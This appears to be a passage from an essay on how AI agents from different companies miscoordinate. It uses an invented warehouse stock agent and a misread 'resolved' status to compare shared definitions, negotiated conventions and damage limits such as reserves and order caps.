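| Read-back | Parties that can restate a message and have time to | Yes, though models may agree too readily | Carries over |
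| Shared monitoring | Operators who reveal their state | Mostly inside one company | Carries over in part |
| Conformity tests of format | Fixed rules for a valid message | Yes | Carries over |
| Conformity tests of understanding | Software that behaves the same way every time | No | Does not carry over |
| Reserves and circuit breakers | A measurable limit, and actions that can wait | Usually | Carries over |

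### A stock agent that falls silent

In an invented example, a warehouse's stock agent reports at 09:00 that 500 kettles are available and then stops responding. The report stays on a shared list. Buying agents for several shops together order 100 kettles an hour, in lots of five. The warehouse ships each order at once and receives no new stock. The shelves are empty by 14:00, but the list still shows 500. If nobody stepped in, by 17:00 the agents would have ordered 300 kettles the warehouse didn't have.

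| Check | Result | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | No alarm, because 500 is a valid number | It can't detect this fault |
| Heartbeat every minute, alarm after three misses | Alarm at 09:03 | The agent sends heartbeats although its counting has stalled |
| Stock and shipments must add up, to within 20 kettles | Alarm at about 09:12 | Some sales are missing from the records |
| Count expires after 15 minutes | Buyers stop using it at 09:15 | A server resends the count with a new time |
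| Alarm if the count is unchanged for 30 minutes | Alarm at 09:30 | Few customers are ordering |
| Separate hourly count by a shelf camera | 400 against 500 at 10:00 | The second source copies the list |
| Read-back before each order | The first order after 09:00 gets no confirmation | Another program confirms automatically |
| Sales stop when orders reach 80% of the last count | Stop at 13:00, with 100 kettles left | Some buyers are outside the scheme |

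The time limit for an unchanged-count alarm is harder to set here than on a grid, where flows hardly ever stay constant. By day the shops place 20 orders an hour. If orders arrive at random, the chance of half an hour passing without one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. At night, with one order an hour, the chance is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, so a half-hour limit would often trigger the alarm when nothing was wrong. The limit therefore has to depend on how many orders the shops normally place at that hour.

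The sum shows both that there is an error and how large it is. It would also detect a mismatch in units. If the stock agent were working properly but counted boxes of four while the shops ordered single kettles, sales of 100 kettles would lower its count by only 25, and the sum would be out by 75 within an hour. But the sum has to include every sale. ENTSO-E lists power lines missing from an area's controller among the usual sources of error, and a shop that orders by telephone could distort the stock total in the same way. ENTSO-E also describes daily manual checks of all cross-border measurements. The equivalent for the shops would be a daily count of the stock on the shelves.

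At 14:30 staff restart the stock agent. It counts the shelves, corrects the list to zero and marks the shortage "resolved", meaning that the list is accurate again. By then the shops have ordered 50 kettles too many. A buying agent interprets "resolved" to mean that these kettles are on their way, and promises its customers delivery.

Nearly every check now passes. The count is fresh, the heartbeat is regular, the camera also shows empty shelves, the sums balance, and "resolved" is a permitted value. These checks compare the reported numbers with the warehouse, and the numbers are correct. No check of the warehouse can settle whether "resolved" refers to the list or to the customers' orders, because that is a convention between the companies. The buying agent could expose the difference by asking "So the 50 kettles will ship today?", but somebody would still have to decide which meaning applies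 from then on.

### Define meanings, negotiate them or limit the damage

Companies could define in advance the words that agents might interpret differently, leave capable agents to work out the meanings, or accept that agents will sometimes misread one another and limit how far the errors spread. Hammond and colleagues partly support all three approaches. They suggest that safety-critical fields may need fixed protocols, expect better models to miscoordinate less, and want automatic pauses.

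Defining terms in advance makes the most sense for words that agents use constantly. Two agents that read "resolved" differently may not notice, so neither would ask for clarification, but a shared definition would still protect them. Auditors can also check messages against it. Suppose that agreeing on a definition costs companies €50,000 in staff time, while a clarifying exchange between agents costs one cent. The definition would pay for itself after five million uses. A common term in a large marketplace might reach that number quickly, but the terms of an unusual request never would.

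Acharya takes this position for agents inside one company. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* They want developers to consider a new kind of model, trained from the start for structured communication and shared tasks. They argue that a model's internal state holds far more information than a sentence, so many different states can produce the same sentence, and the receiver can't recover the original state. The errors then accumulate from message to message.

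The premise is right, but it doesn't show that human language is unsuitable. A receiver needs only the part of the sender's state that matters for the task, and "40 kettles will ship on Tuesday" conveys that well enough. If agents exchanged internal states directly, different models might understand each other even less. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that models as similar as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 draw the boundaries between meanings differently. People would also be unable to read the messages, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that natural language makes human oversight easier.

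Standards bodies are mostly working on other layers. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It does not mention shared definitions of the terms agents exchange. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less duplication than one might expect between these two bodies, which develop many web and internet standards, and lists wider efforts that include identity, authorisation and discovery. Definitions for a field such as retail will probably have to come from that industry, as the CIM came from the power industry's research institute.

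Standards may also arrive too late or stay in use despite their flaws. The IEC took nine years to publish the core of the CIM, whereas MCP went through a major redesign within two years of its launch. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed protocol can be hard to abandon once everyone uses it. Their example is BGP, which internet providers use to tell one another what routes they offer. BGP has no way to verify those claims. In 2008 a Pakistani provider that wanted to block YouTube at home accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. Providers have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

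Davidson and colleagues make the best case for negotiation. They argue that nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation, so agents from different developers will have to work out a common language as they go. Hammond and colleagues add that agents with the same preferences can coordinate simply by having one announce its plan and the others follow. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which agents negotiate a data format in ordinary language and then use it for the rest of their exchanges. The stock and buying agents could use this method to agree once on what "resolved" means and store the definition.

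The evidence for relying on agents to establish shared conventions is mixed. Most of the 32 models in the maze experiments did worse in pairs than alone. But when OpenAI's o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model took over, the pair did substantially better. Bringing o3 in after several exchanges between weak models helped less. By 2025, some models could therefore establish shared conventions, most effectively at the start of an exchange. Davidson and colleagues warn against hoping that this skill will emerge by itself and want developers to train for it.

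The computation needed for a negotiation also grows faster than its length, because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn. In a dialogue of 50 turns with messages of 200 tokens (word fragments), the agents write 10,000 tokens but read about 245,000. The larger problem is that agents negotiate a term's meaning only if one of them suspects that they understand it differently, and in the kettle example neither did.

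Chan and colleagues point out that ways of limiting damage, such as human oversight and rollbacks, help a company even if few others adopt them, whereas agent IDs and communication protocols are useful only if other parties recognise them. A company can therefore limit its own agents' spending or orders today without persuading anyone else. Such limits also work against lies, software faults and misreadings that nobody anticipated. Hammond and colleagues want safety-critical systems to fail gradually instead of in sudden cascades. The European grid split of January 2021 supports this approach. Operators failed to prevent it, as they had failed to prevent a similar split in 2006, but reserves and contracted cuts in demand kept nearly all customers supplied.

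None of these researchers proposes relying on limits alone, which can miss small errors. If a shop's agents handle 10,000 refunds of €80 a month and pay 1% of them twice because they interpret "resolved" differently, the shop loses €8,000 a month. That is about three duplicate refunds a day, too few to trigger any sensible limit. A shared definition of "resolved" would prevent the loss, and a monthly comparison of refunds with complaints would at least detect it.
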